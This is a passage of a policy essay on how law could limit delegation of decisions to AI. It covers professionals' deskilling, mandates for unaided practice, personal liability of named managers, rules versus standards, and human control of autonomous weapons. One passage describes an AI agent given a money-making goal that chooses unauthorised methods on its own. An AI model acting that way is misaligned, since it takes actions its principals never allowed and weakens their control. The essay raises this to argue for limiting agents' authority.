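In January 2013, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Later that year it adopted a binding rule that requires simulator training in recovering from a stall and in flying by hand with unreliable speed readings, and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. An older rule requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Inspectors can easily check whether a pilot has done so,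 but it is weak evidence of how the pilot would cope with a failure at 35,000 feet.

### Doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of performance. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, they used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the tool.

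The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials have overstated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had already come to depend on it.

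The before-and-after design leaves room for other explanations of the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had space for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the groups probably remain, and points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could also happen if those initial rates were high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

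Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and in a later reply to letters they called the study hypothesis-generating. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years of experience to lose a skill. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. If so, they still had the skill but did not fully use it, and a formal test might not detect the problem because people try hard on tests.

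Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors this was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after its removal their results did not differ significantly from the first phase. (Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.)

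Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If so, any loss of skill may be temporary. That would be fairly good news for a bank, because its officers might recover their skill with practice, but they would be at their worst just after the software failed.

The Polish study also suggests that AI-free days may not be enough to preserve skill. Doctors there worked without AI in 47% of examinations after its introduction, yet their adenoma detection rate without AI still fell. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports no such decline over three years at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The share of unaided work was roughly the same in both places, and nobody yet knows how much practice is enough.

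### People who learn the job with AI

Newcomers who never acquire a skill may be a bigger problem than experienced staff who lose it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a coding task that used an unfamiliar programming library. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had been given an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without one. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster.

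The experiment covered a single short session, so it does not show that programmers forget what they already know. The evidence on experienced programmers is mostly about their habits. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

A mandate could therefore treat recruits differently from experienced staff. If the example lender hired four new officers a year, and each decided their first 500 applications without software, spending an hour on each, the work would take 2,000 hours a year, about 3% of its officers' total time.

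### Four kinds of mandate

A law could require periodic tests, days without AI, a random selection of real cases for people to decide unaided, or drills in which the organisation switches its software off. The table shows how much officer time modest versions would take at the example lender, assuming an unaided decision takes an hour and an officer works eight hours a day.

| Mandate | What the officers do | Share of their time | Main weakness |
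|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic test | Each decides 20 past applications, twice a year | 2.5% | They know it is a test |
| Machine-free day | All decide new applications without the score, one day a month | 6% | They can leave hard cases until the next day |
| Random cases | Each decides 100 new applications a year without the score | 6% | Some applicants wait longer and may get a worse decision |
| Drill | The bank switches the software off for a day, unannounced, twice a year | 1% | It gives little practice |

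Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work and rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice without AI and to measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. But they argue that losing some practice can be harmless if doctors put the attention they save to better use, such as checking parts of the bowel that are hard to see. Requiring doctors to keep every old skill could take time away from new ones.

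Of the four, only drills test the organisation as well as its people. The example lender receives about 2,740 applications on an average day, and 40 officers working without AI could decide only 320 of them, however skilled they were. A drill would show whether the bank had a plan for the backlog, such as deciding first for applicants about to lose a house purchase, and whether the officers could carry it out.

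### Keeping 5% of applications for people

Suppose the law required officers to decide a random 5% of the example lender's applications, or 50,000 a year, without seeing any output from the software. At an hour each, these would take 78% of the officers' time, leaving about nine minutes for each of the remaining 95,000 borderline cases instead of 38. To keep the 38 minutes, the lender would need 29 more officers. At $80,000 a year each, they would cost about $2.3 million a year, or $2.30 per application.

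If the 40 original officers shared the work equally, each would get 1,250 unaided cases. That may be far more than an officer needs to stay skilled, and the burden would grow with the bank. With ten million applications, deciding 5% of them unaided would occupy 313 officers full time, although an officer doesn't need more practice just because the bank has more customers. A rule requiring 100 unaided cases per officer would make more sense for maintaining skill. But the bank could then reduce the burden by dismissing officers, so the rule would have to be combined with a minimum staffing rule.

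The bank could also save money by drawing the 5% only from borderline cases, which would add about 1,800 hours a year, or 3% of the officers' time. But the officers would hardly ever see an ordinary application, and would learn nothing about the 900,000 that the software decides alone.

Giving officers a random 5% of all applications would allow a fair comparison with the software, because chance would determine who handled each applicant. If the officers approved three-quarters of their 50,000 cases and 3% of those borrowers defaulted, the bank could reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point between their default rate and the software's. It would also have to compare approval rates, since an officer who approves only the safest applicants will have few defaults.

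The bank could learn much less about any one officer from the same data. She would approve about 940 loans, of which 28 might default. With so few defaults, her underlying number could be anywhere from about 19 to 40. The results would also arrive years late, and the bank would never learn whether the people she refused would have repaid. To tell whether officers were losing skill, the bank would need to have measured their performance before it introduced the software, as the Polish study did.

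The sample also would not show how officers handle emergencies. If one application in 10,000 came from an organised fraud, the 50,000 random cases would include about five, so most officers would not see one all year. Practising on ordinary cases may not prepare officers for the unusual ones, where the bank would need them most.

Setting aside some cases to be decided without AI can also harm the people in them. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, a hospital that kept 500 of its 10,000 yearly examinations free of AI would miss adenomas in about 40 more patients a year than if it used AI in all of them. Zhou's own hospital found no significant benefit from AI, so the harm may be much smaller.

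A bank could protect applicants by running the software after the officer decides and sending disagreements to a second officer. The officer would also get quick feedback, which Bainbridge considered essential for learning. The drawback is that she would know someone will check her work. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment with mammograms in which readers detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

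### Tests that drift, and skills that nobody needs

A test can gradually stop measuring the skill it was meant to measure. Before the Air France accident, US pilots practised responding to an approaching stall, and the standard called for a minimal loss of altitude. In 2010 the FAA warned that some instructors and examiners had interpreted this too strictly. Pilots could learn to hold their altitude, and pass the test by doing so, when they should have lowered the nose to regain lift.

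Loan tests could go wrong in a similar way if the files came from a year of low unemployment, or from before forged payslips became convincing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of how well people oversee AI are subject to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. A regulator could replace the files every year with recent cases, including some that had fooled other banks.

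Lawmakers also have to decide which skills are worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators, and few people would pay accountants to practise long division. But institutions can easily give up a skill too early. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006, then brought it back about a decade later, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

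A reasonable rule would require people to keep only the skills they would need to notice that the software was failing, or to manage without it. Loan officers, for example, should be able to tell whether an income is plausible for a given job, but they don't need to be able to calculate a default probability by hand.

Some tasks have always been beyond human ability. A bank's software may check each card payment for fraud in a fraction of a second by comparing it with millions of others, which no officer could learn to do. Bainbridge noted that when a computer makes decisions because human judgement is inadequate, a person cannot check each one. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable overall.

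For such tasks, a mandate could require people to practise running a simpler substitute. The bank's staff, for example, might rehearse switching to a rule that refuses all card payments above $200 until engineers have repaired the software. Bainbridge wrote that nobody should build an industrial process that can fail within seconds if no reliable automatic response to a failure is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By the same reasoning, an organisation should not delegate a task to software if it has no safe way to manage without that software.

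## Making a named person answer for AI decisions

A named accountable person answers personally for decisions in a given area. Suppose the example lender's head of lending could lose her savings and her right to work in banking if the bank wrongly refused thousands of applicants. She would hesitate to hand borderline cases to software she could not vouch for. The rule would not have to mention AI or count automated decisions, because she would answer for the refusals whether software or her officers made them.

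The threat of a penalty has to fall on a person because fines do not deter software. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the economics of delegation to AI. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which people usually rely on when they delegate to other people, may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. They may still work on the manager who decides how much to delegate to the agents.

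### The UK's senior managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish individual bankers because so many people had shared in each decision. A parliamentary commission blamed an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* recounts. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime now requires each firm to allocate responsibilities to named senior managers. It began with banks in 2016 and has covered most financial firms since December 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, enforce it.

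According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a senior manager if rules are broken in her area and she did not take the steps they could reasonably expect of her. They can also act if she breaches conduct rules, which require reasonable steps to control her part of the business. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

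In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new IT platform, which failed at once and disrupted services until December. The chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had assured the board that the main supplier was ready. According to the Bank of England, he had not made sure that TSB got enough evidence of this from the supplier. The PRA fined him £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling, and the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. A manager who buys an AI lending model and passes on the seller's assurances could be in a similar position.

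The regulators have declined to create a separate senior manager for AI. If the example lender were British, its heads of lending, operations and risk might all answer for the same software, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that any of them could avoid responsibility by blaming the others. The law firm is less sure about what counts as reasonable. It imagines a manager who tests a tool carefully and approves it knowing that it has flaws nobody can yet remove. The average wait for an answer falls from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same outcome as before, but the tool fails the other 5% badly. There would be strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, though this is open to dispute. At the example lender, the same failure rate could seriously harm 50,000 applicants a year without any individual being at fault.

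Sheldon Mills's review for the FCA, as summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), found that the regime helps to stop firms from treating fines as a cost of growth. But it also found the regime under strain, because managers may find it hard to show that they had meaningful control when AI acts within set boundaries and people only monitor it.

There is some evidence that personal liability makes firms delegate less to AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee apparently heard that fear of liability, along with unclear rules, may be holding back AI in parts of the financial industry. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). This is consistent with liability restraining delegation, although firms may also keep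 people involved because the agents are unreliable. However, the FCA reported in October 2026 that some firms had deployed AI before deciding how staff could challenge it or raise problems, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

The regime has led to few sanctions. The FCA's *Freedom of Information* response of 2020 listed 34 investigations involving senior managers since 2016. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* gave a later count of 64 investigations under the regime, more than half of them still open, and one sanction. That was a fine of about £642,000 in 2018 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. Abarca's case came next, and JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* described a fine of £118,808 on the former head of Wyelands Bank as only the third success.

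Several recent cases concern managers who kept information from the regulator. For example, Saunders reports in *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings* that the FCA decided to fine the chief executive of BancTrust for failing to disclose three matters. It is probably easier for a regulator to prove that a manager withheld a fact than that she trusted an AI system too much.

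The UK government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes removing from statute the detailed rules on recording each manager's responsibilities and leaving regulators to set their own. It would also remove the statutory duty to certify, every year, the fitness of less senior staff who could do serious harm. Because that duty applies to employees, a bank that replaces a certified adviser with software has one fewer person to certify, which slightly favours delegation unless regulators require an equivalent check on the software.

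### Signing for accounts and trading software

The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to sign a certificate for each quarterly and annual report. They certify that to their knowledge the report contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful. The finance chief may let AI agents prepare the accounts, but she still has to sign. Many executives first ask their subordinates to sign similar certificates, which spreads the duty to vouch for the accounts through the company.

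The phrase "to their knowledge" protects executives who did not know, so prosecutors have to prove that an executive knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

Trading firms delegate far more than accountants do, since nobody could approve orders that software sends within milliseconds. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits. Their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Under EU rules, a person designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must also have a "kill" function that cancels all its open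 orders at once.

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million when its order-routing system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the system's eight servers, and the new instructions accidentally switched on an old function still on the eighth. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

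The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 but did not charge any individual. It found that the firm had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the technician's work, and no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. It also found the chief executive's certificate defective, because the certificate described the firm's processes without stating that its controls complied.

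Knight lost about 38 times what it was fined and survived only because investors put in $400 million, so it already had a very strong incentive to avoid the error. A larger personal penalty would have helped only if it had led somebody to look for the fault beforehand. Specific duties, such as having a kill function, are more useful here because an inspector can check that they are met before anything goes wrong.

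### What a manager stands to lose

A simple calculation shows when personal liability restrains a manager. Let B be what she gains personally by delegating, N the number of decisions, e the share that are wrong, c the chance that the regulator traces a wrong decision to her and punishes her, and F the penalty. If she considers only her own income, she delegates when

B > N × e × c × F.

Suppose the example lender's head of lending can hand the 100,000 borderline cases to software. Doing so would save the bank the $3.2 million a year it spends on its 40 officers, and her bonus would rise by $100,000. Each wrong decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing her $30,000 in fines and lost earnings.

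| Software's error rate | Errors she pays for in an average year | Her expected loss | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | $150,000 | Keep the officers |
| 3% | 3 | $90,000 | Delegate |
| 1% | 1 | $30,000 | Delegate |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | $3,000 | Delegate |

The named person starts delegating to the AI when its error rate falls below about 3.3%, so the law no longer limits delegation even though it hasn't changed. To keep her expected loss at $150,000 when the error rate is 0.1%, the regulator would have to charge her $1.5 million for each error, which makes the penalty for a mistake highest when mistakes are rarest. A penalty also stops working once it exceeds what a person owns, unless the law adds prison or a ban from the industry.

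Liability does not limit the scale of delegation either. If there were ten times as many borderline cases, her expected loss would rise tenfold, but so would the saving and probably her bonus, so she would still delegate at any error rate below 3.3%.

The calculation so far leaves out the officers' mistakes. If they were wrong in 4% of cases and she were liable for those mistakes in the same way, she would already expect to lose $120,000 a year. Software with a 5% error rate would add only $30,000, so she would delegate at once. If its error rate were 3%, delegating would reduce her expected loss by $30,000, so liability would give her another reason to remove the officers.

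Making someone answer for mistakes therefore discourages errors but does not cap delegation. That may be enough for people who mainly fear bad decisions, because the manager delegates more only as the software's decisions improve. It offers little to those who fear that people will lose their influence over institutions, because the officers would be replaced just as the software became good.

The real chance of punishment may be much lower than the one in the table. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that Staley was fined £642,430. The FCA counted 811 banks, building societies and credit unions in the regime, so one fine of that size in seven years averages about £113 per institution per year. This leaves out the harm a long investigation does to a career, and managers may fear punishment more than the odds justify. An industry figure quoted by GRIP said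 that directors nod off when they hear about company fines but pay attention when they might be fined themselves.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame for it despite having little control over it. The operator protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

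In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not predict her path, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but she had no say in Uber's decision to disable the emergency braking or in how it supervised its drivers.

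At the example lender, the obvious crumple zone is the officer who has 3.84 minutes for each application and whose name appears on every refusal. Punishing her would not restrain delegation, because she did not decide to delegate. A better rule would match responsibility to authority. Li and colleagues hold that whoever signs off needs the evidence, time and powers to act. The head of lending is a much better person to name, because she can set the threshold, hire more officers or switch the software off.

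Addleshaw Goddard points out that a detailed check may not be realistic for proprietary tools bought from outside. If regulators required one, managers could not use tools they cannot inspect, which would limit delegation. If regulators accepted the seller's test results instead, a manager could vouch for a tool she does not understand.

AI agents raise a further difficulty because they choose their own means. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment, without saying which methods it may use. A manager who gave such an order might claim that she never authorised what the agent did. Blycha and colleagues argue that this is no excuse, because an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk of using it. They say a responsible director would have to limit such an agent's authority and keep the power to revoke it. Both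 they and Li and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong statement about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument, but it made the airline pay rather than a manager.

### Insurance, scapegoats and harms without a culprit

If a company pays its manager's fines, the threat to her largely disappears. FCA rules forbid a firm from paying or insuring against a fine the regulator imposes on an employee, but the firm can still pay her more for taking the risk. In the first row of the table, the head of lending keeps the officers because by delegating she would gain $100,000 but expect to lose $150,000. If the bank raised her bonus to $160,000, she would delegate. The extra $60,000 is small compared with the $3.2 million the bank would save.

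Insurance can also be useful. Blycha and colleagues warn that if the law made organisations strictly liable for their agents, meaning liable even when they had not been careless, and they had no way to manage or insure the risk, they might be unable to use agents at all. An insurer could require tests and limits before covering a system. Insuring the organisation can still leave the manager personally accountable.

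A firm can also name a scapegoat, such as an executive close to retirement who has little to lose and does not ask questions. The UK regime guards against this by requiring firms to get regulators' approval before appointing senior managers. The planned reform would let firms notify regulators of some appointments instead of seeking approval, and a minority of consultation respondents warned that internal pressure could lead to unsuitable choices. Someone appointed this way would still have a senior manager's duties, but the regulator would have less chance to ask whether she had real power.

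Some harms are nobody's fault. Suppose ten banks buy the same model, and it rejects nearly everyone who has changed jobs three times in two years. Each head of lending can show that she tested the model and that it predicts defaults well, but the applicants cannot borrow from any of the banks. The gradual loss of human influence is a larger version of this problem, since each step towards it may be reasonable on its own. The UK regime partly addresses the lending problem, because conduct rules can require managers to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". That covers the total effect of one bank's decisions on its customers, but not the combined effect of ten banks' decisions.

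Lawmakers could make a named person responsible for complying with a separate limit on delegation, instead of for errors. This could address both the difficulty of finding someone at fault and the weakening of the deterrent as software makes fewer errors. For example, the law could require human officers to decide all 200,000 refusals at the example lender, and the head of lending to certify each year that they had. If a breach had a 10% chance of discovery and cost her $2 million, her expected loss from delegating the refusals would be $200,000, whether the software was wrong in 5% of cases or in none. The law would also need to require enough time for each review, because otherwise the certificate would show only that somebody had clicked "refuse".

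### When the state delegates

Officials often have protection that bankers lack. In the United States, someone who sues an official for violating her constitutional rights usually has to show that earlier law had clearly established that right. This is difficult when the official has used AI in a way no court has considered. Even when plaintiffs win, the official rarely pays. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz studied civil rights cases against officers in 81 law enforcement agencies and found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered, so F in the calculation above would be close to zero.

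Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. From 2015 the government estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded that they repay apparent overpayments. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. The responsible department had received legal advice in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law. The Australian Public Service Commission later found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, and those still employed were reprimanded, fined or demoted. Taxpayers funded the refunds and compensation.

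Britain's rules on government spending could serve as a model for AI decisions. The senior official in each department, the accounting officer, answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If the official considers a minister's spending plan improper, unworkable or poor value, the official must ask for a written direction to proceed. The minister then takes responsibility, and the government normally publishes the direction. A similar rule for AI would let an official who could not vouch for an AI benefits system refuse to run it until a minister ordered it in writing. The rule would not need fines, but it would depend on legislators and voters caring who had signed.

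International criminal law already holds commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act. Lawyers disagree on whether this extends to AI weapons, since a machine has no criminal intent. The United States, China and Russia are also not members of the International Criminal Court. If these countries agreed to limit military AI, each could name an officer responsible for compliance, so the others would know whom to question. But only the officer's own government could punish a breach, and that government might have ordered it.

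## Fixed rules or general standards

A limit on delegation to AI can be a bright-line rule or a standard. An inspector can tell from plain facts whether someone has broken a bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 75 miles an hour. A standard states a principle, such as driving at a reasonable speed, that someone has to interpret in each case. For a few years in the 1990s, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, only a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In 1998 the state's highest court struck the law down as too vague, in the case of a man ticketed for driving at 85, and the legislature then set a limit of 75.

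Limits on AI include both fixed rules and general standards. A minimum review time of ten minutes is a fixed rule, while "meaningful" oversight and California's phrase "primarily relies" are standards.

### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules and standards differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, whereas a judge or regulator decides what a standard requires after they act. Rules therefore take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to apply, both for people guessing what the law expects and for judges deciding whether they complied. Rules suit frequent, similar acts, because lawmakers do the work once and everyone else saves effort each time, while standards suit rare, varied ones.

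Suppose that, for one kind of bank decision, a rule costs $500,000 more to write than a standard, because the regulator has to study how long a proper review takes. Suppose also that checking one case costs $50 less under the rule, because an inspector only has to read a log. If W is the extra cost of writing the rule and A is the saving on each case, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

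W / A = 10,000.

The example lender receives 950,000 small-loan applications a year, so it would pass that number in under four days. At 400 repossessions a year, it would take 25 years to reach the same number, and a rule about AI is unlikely to stay sensible for that long.

Nobody checks every case, and a large organisation usually turns a standard into its own rule. The bank's lawyers might decide once that "meaningful" consideration means four minutes, and all 40 officers would follow that. So when the legislature chooses between a rule and a standard, it is partly deciding whether it or the bank picks the number.

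Delegated decisions are frequent, which favours rules, but organisations keep inventing new ways to make them, which favours standards. A minimum reading time makes sense for an officer who reads one file after another, but little sense for one who supervises seven AI managers with seven agents each.

Kaplow treats a law's complexity as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, although people often assume that rules are crude and standards are subtle. Lawmakers can write a rule with twenty exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard by asking one simple question. If a rule catches the wrong people, lawmakers may therefore need to add detail rather than replace it with a standard, although each added exception makes the rule more work to write.

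### One clause drafted three ways

Suppose lawmakers want an officer at the example lender to consider every application before the bank refuses it. They could write the clause in three ways.

- Bright-line rule: The bank may not refuse an application unless an officer has had the file open for at least ten minutes.
- Standard: The bank may not refuse an application unless an officer has given it meaningful consideration.
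- Mixed form: The bank may not refuse an application unless an officer has given it meaningful consideration. If she had the file open for less than ten minutes, the court presumes that she did not, unless the bank proves otherwise. If she had it open for longer, the court presumes that she did, unless the applicant proves otherwise.

Suppose three bank officers each refuse a loan application. The first applicant is 17 and the bank may lend only to adults, so the officer checks his passport and refuses him in 30 seconds. The second officer opens the file, answers her email for 12 minutes and confirms the software's refusal without reading the file. The third spends seven minutes on the software's summary, finds it convincing and refuses, but the summary left out the applicant's second job, which the original documents show.

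| Refusal | Fair result | Bright-line rule | Standard | Mixed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant aged 17, 30 seconds | Lawful | Bank wrongly caught | Lawful | Lawful once the bank shows the passport |
| Unread file, 12 minutes | Breach | Bank wrongly freed | Breach, if anyone can prove it | Bank wrongly freed, unless the applicant has proof |
| Summary only, seven minutes | Breach | Breach | Depends on the court | Breach, unless the bank proves she did enough |

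The rule correctly makes the last refusal unlawful, but only by luck, since the refusal would have been lawful if the officer had spent three more minutes on the same summary. The standard may wrongly allow it, because the officer can explain her decision and a court might accept her explanation. Under the standard, the bank would also have to wait for a judgment to learn whether such refusals are lawful, and it might refuse hundreds of thousands of people in the meantime.

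The rule's mistakes waste officers' time. If 60,000 of the 200,000 refusals that the software now makes alone are as obvious as the 17-year-old's, officers would spend 10,000 hours keeping those files open for ten minutes each, when they could deal with them properly in 500. The difference is about 15% of their working time. Lawmakers could add exceptions for applicants under 18, then for duplicate applications and missing documents, but they would have to think of each one.

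The mixed form does best in the table, but its result for the unread file depends on evidence that only the bank holds. The applicant does not know how the officer spent her 12 minutes. The law could help by requiring a record of which documents the officer opened and giving it to any applicant who challenges a refusal. It could also drop the presumption in the bank's favour, so that a long review would prove nothing either way. The bank could still rebut the presumption against it 60,000 times a year with a one-line note, and a regulator would have to sample those notes to check whether they were true.

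### The case for each form

The best argument for bright-line rules is that they help people inside the organisation. An officer whose manager tells her to hurry can point to the ten-minute minimum, whereas a junior employee will probably lose an argument about what counts as "meaningful". Rules also make breaches easier to punish and let rivals who have agreed to hold back see who hasn't. Under a standard, a bank can always claim that four minutes is the most it can afford, because it knows its own costs better than the regulator.

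The best argument for standards is that nobody yet knows which numbers a rule should set. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment had about an hour and still mostly followed their agent, so a ten-minute minimum for review could be far too low, or irrelevant. A standard lets a court use what researchers have learned by the time of the case and consider facts that lawmakers did not foresee. The Amsterdam judges who ruled against Uber asked what its reviewers were qualified to do, and a rule about minutes would have prevented them from considering that.

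Standards can also become more exact with use, as each court ruling settles what the words mean for similar cases. This requires a court that hears enough cases and whose rulings both sides accept. Banks and their regulators have such a court, but states that limit their own use of AI in war generally do not.

### Two phrases for human control of weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Governments and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how to describe the role humans should keep, and both main proposals are general standards.

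According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. It was a central theme of United Nations talks by the following year, but it still has no agreed definition. Liu and Xu describe how the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it by linking control to moral responsibility. They set two conditions. The process that leads to the act must respond to reasons for and against it, and the person must own that process. These conditions explain why a commander who cannot influence a weapon shouldn't count as controlling it, but an inspector could not check either one from a log.

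The US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. Weapons must be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply those levels of judgement. This condition does not require anyone to exercise judgement during an attack. The word "appropriate" permits a different level for each weapon. In a summary of the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense uses the same word for the care that operators must take and for how well the weapon must perform.

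"Meaningful human control" gives campaigners a minimum standard they can apply to any new weapon, even one whose design they did not foresee. It also focuses on whether a person can affect the outcome. But governments cannot tell from it which weapons they would have to give up. For example, many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and the phrase leaves unclear whether switching the gun on is enough control.

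Under the US wording, which calls for "appropriate" human judgement, switching on an autonomous weapon could well be enough if the commander had considered the risks. The United States can also argue that less control sometimes serves human judgement better. A soldier controls where he aims an unguided rocket, but a missile that steers itself may be more likely to hit what his commander intended. Liu and Xu note that Washington has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. That criticism is fair, but "appropriate" is no clearer, and under its own directive the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

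Directive 3000.09 partly makes up for this vagueness with fixed procedures. Senior officials have to review certain autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops them and again before it fields them, and anyone can check whether a review took place. But the directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets to an officer would probably fall outside it.

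### How "appropriate" can change without an amendment

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the guidance states that a human initiates actions in current systems and foresees systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

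These statements can both be true, since one is about the future and the other about the present. Both are compatible with "appropriate levels of human judgment". If officials come to believe that monitoring is appropriate in fast battles, practice can change a great deal while the wording stays the same. A rule requiring an officer to approve each target would have to be repealed first, and Congress and the public would be more likely to notice the change.

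The wording may change as well. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of rapid changes, including any that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. The update was due by early September, but there seems to be no public version. Tan (2026) favours a modest revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which describes a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

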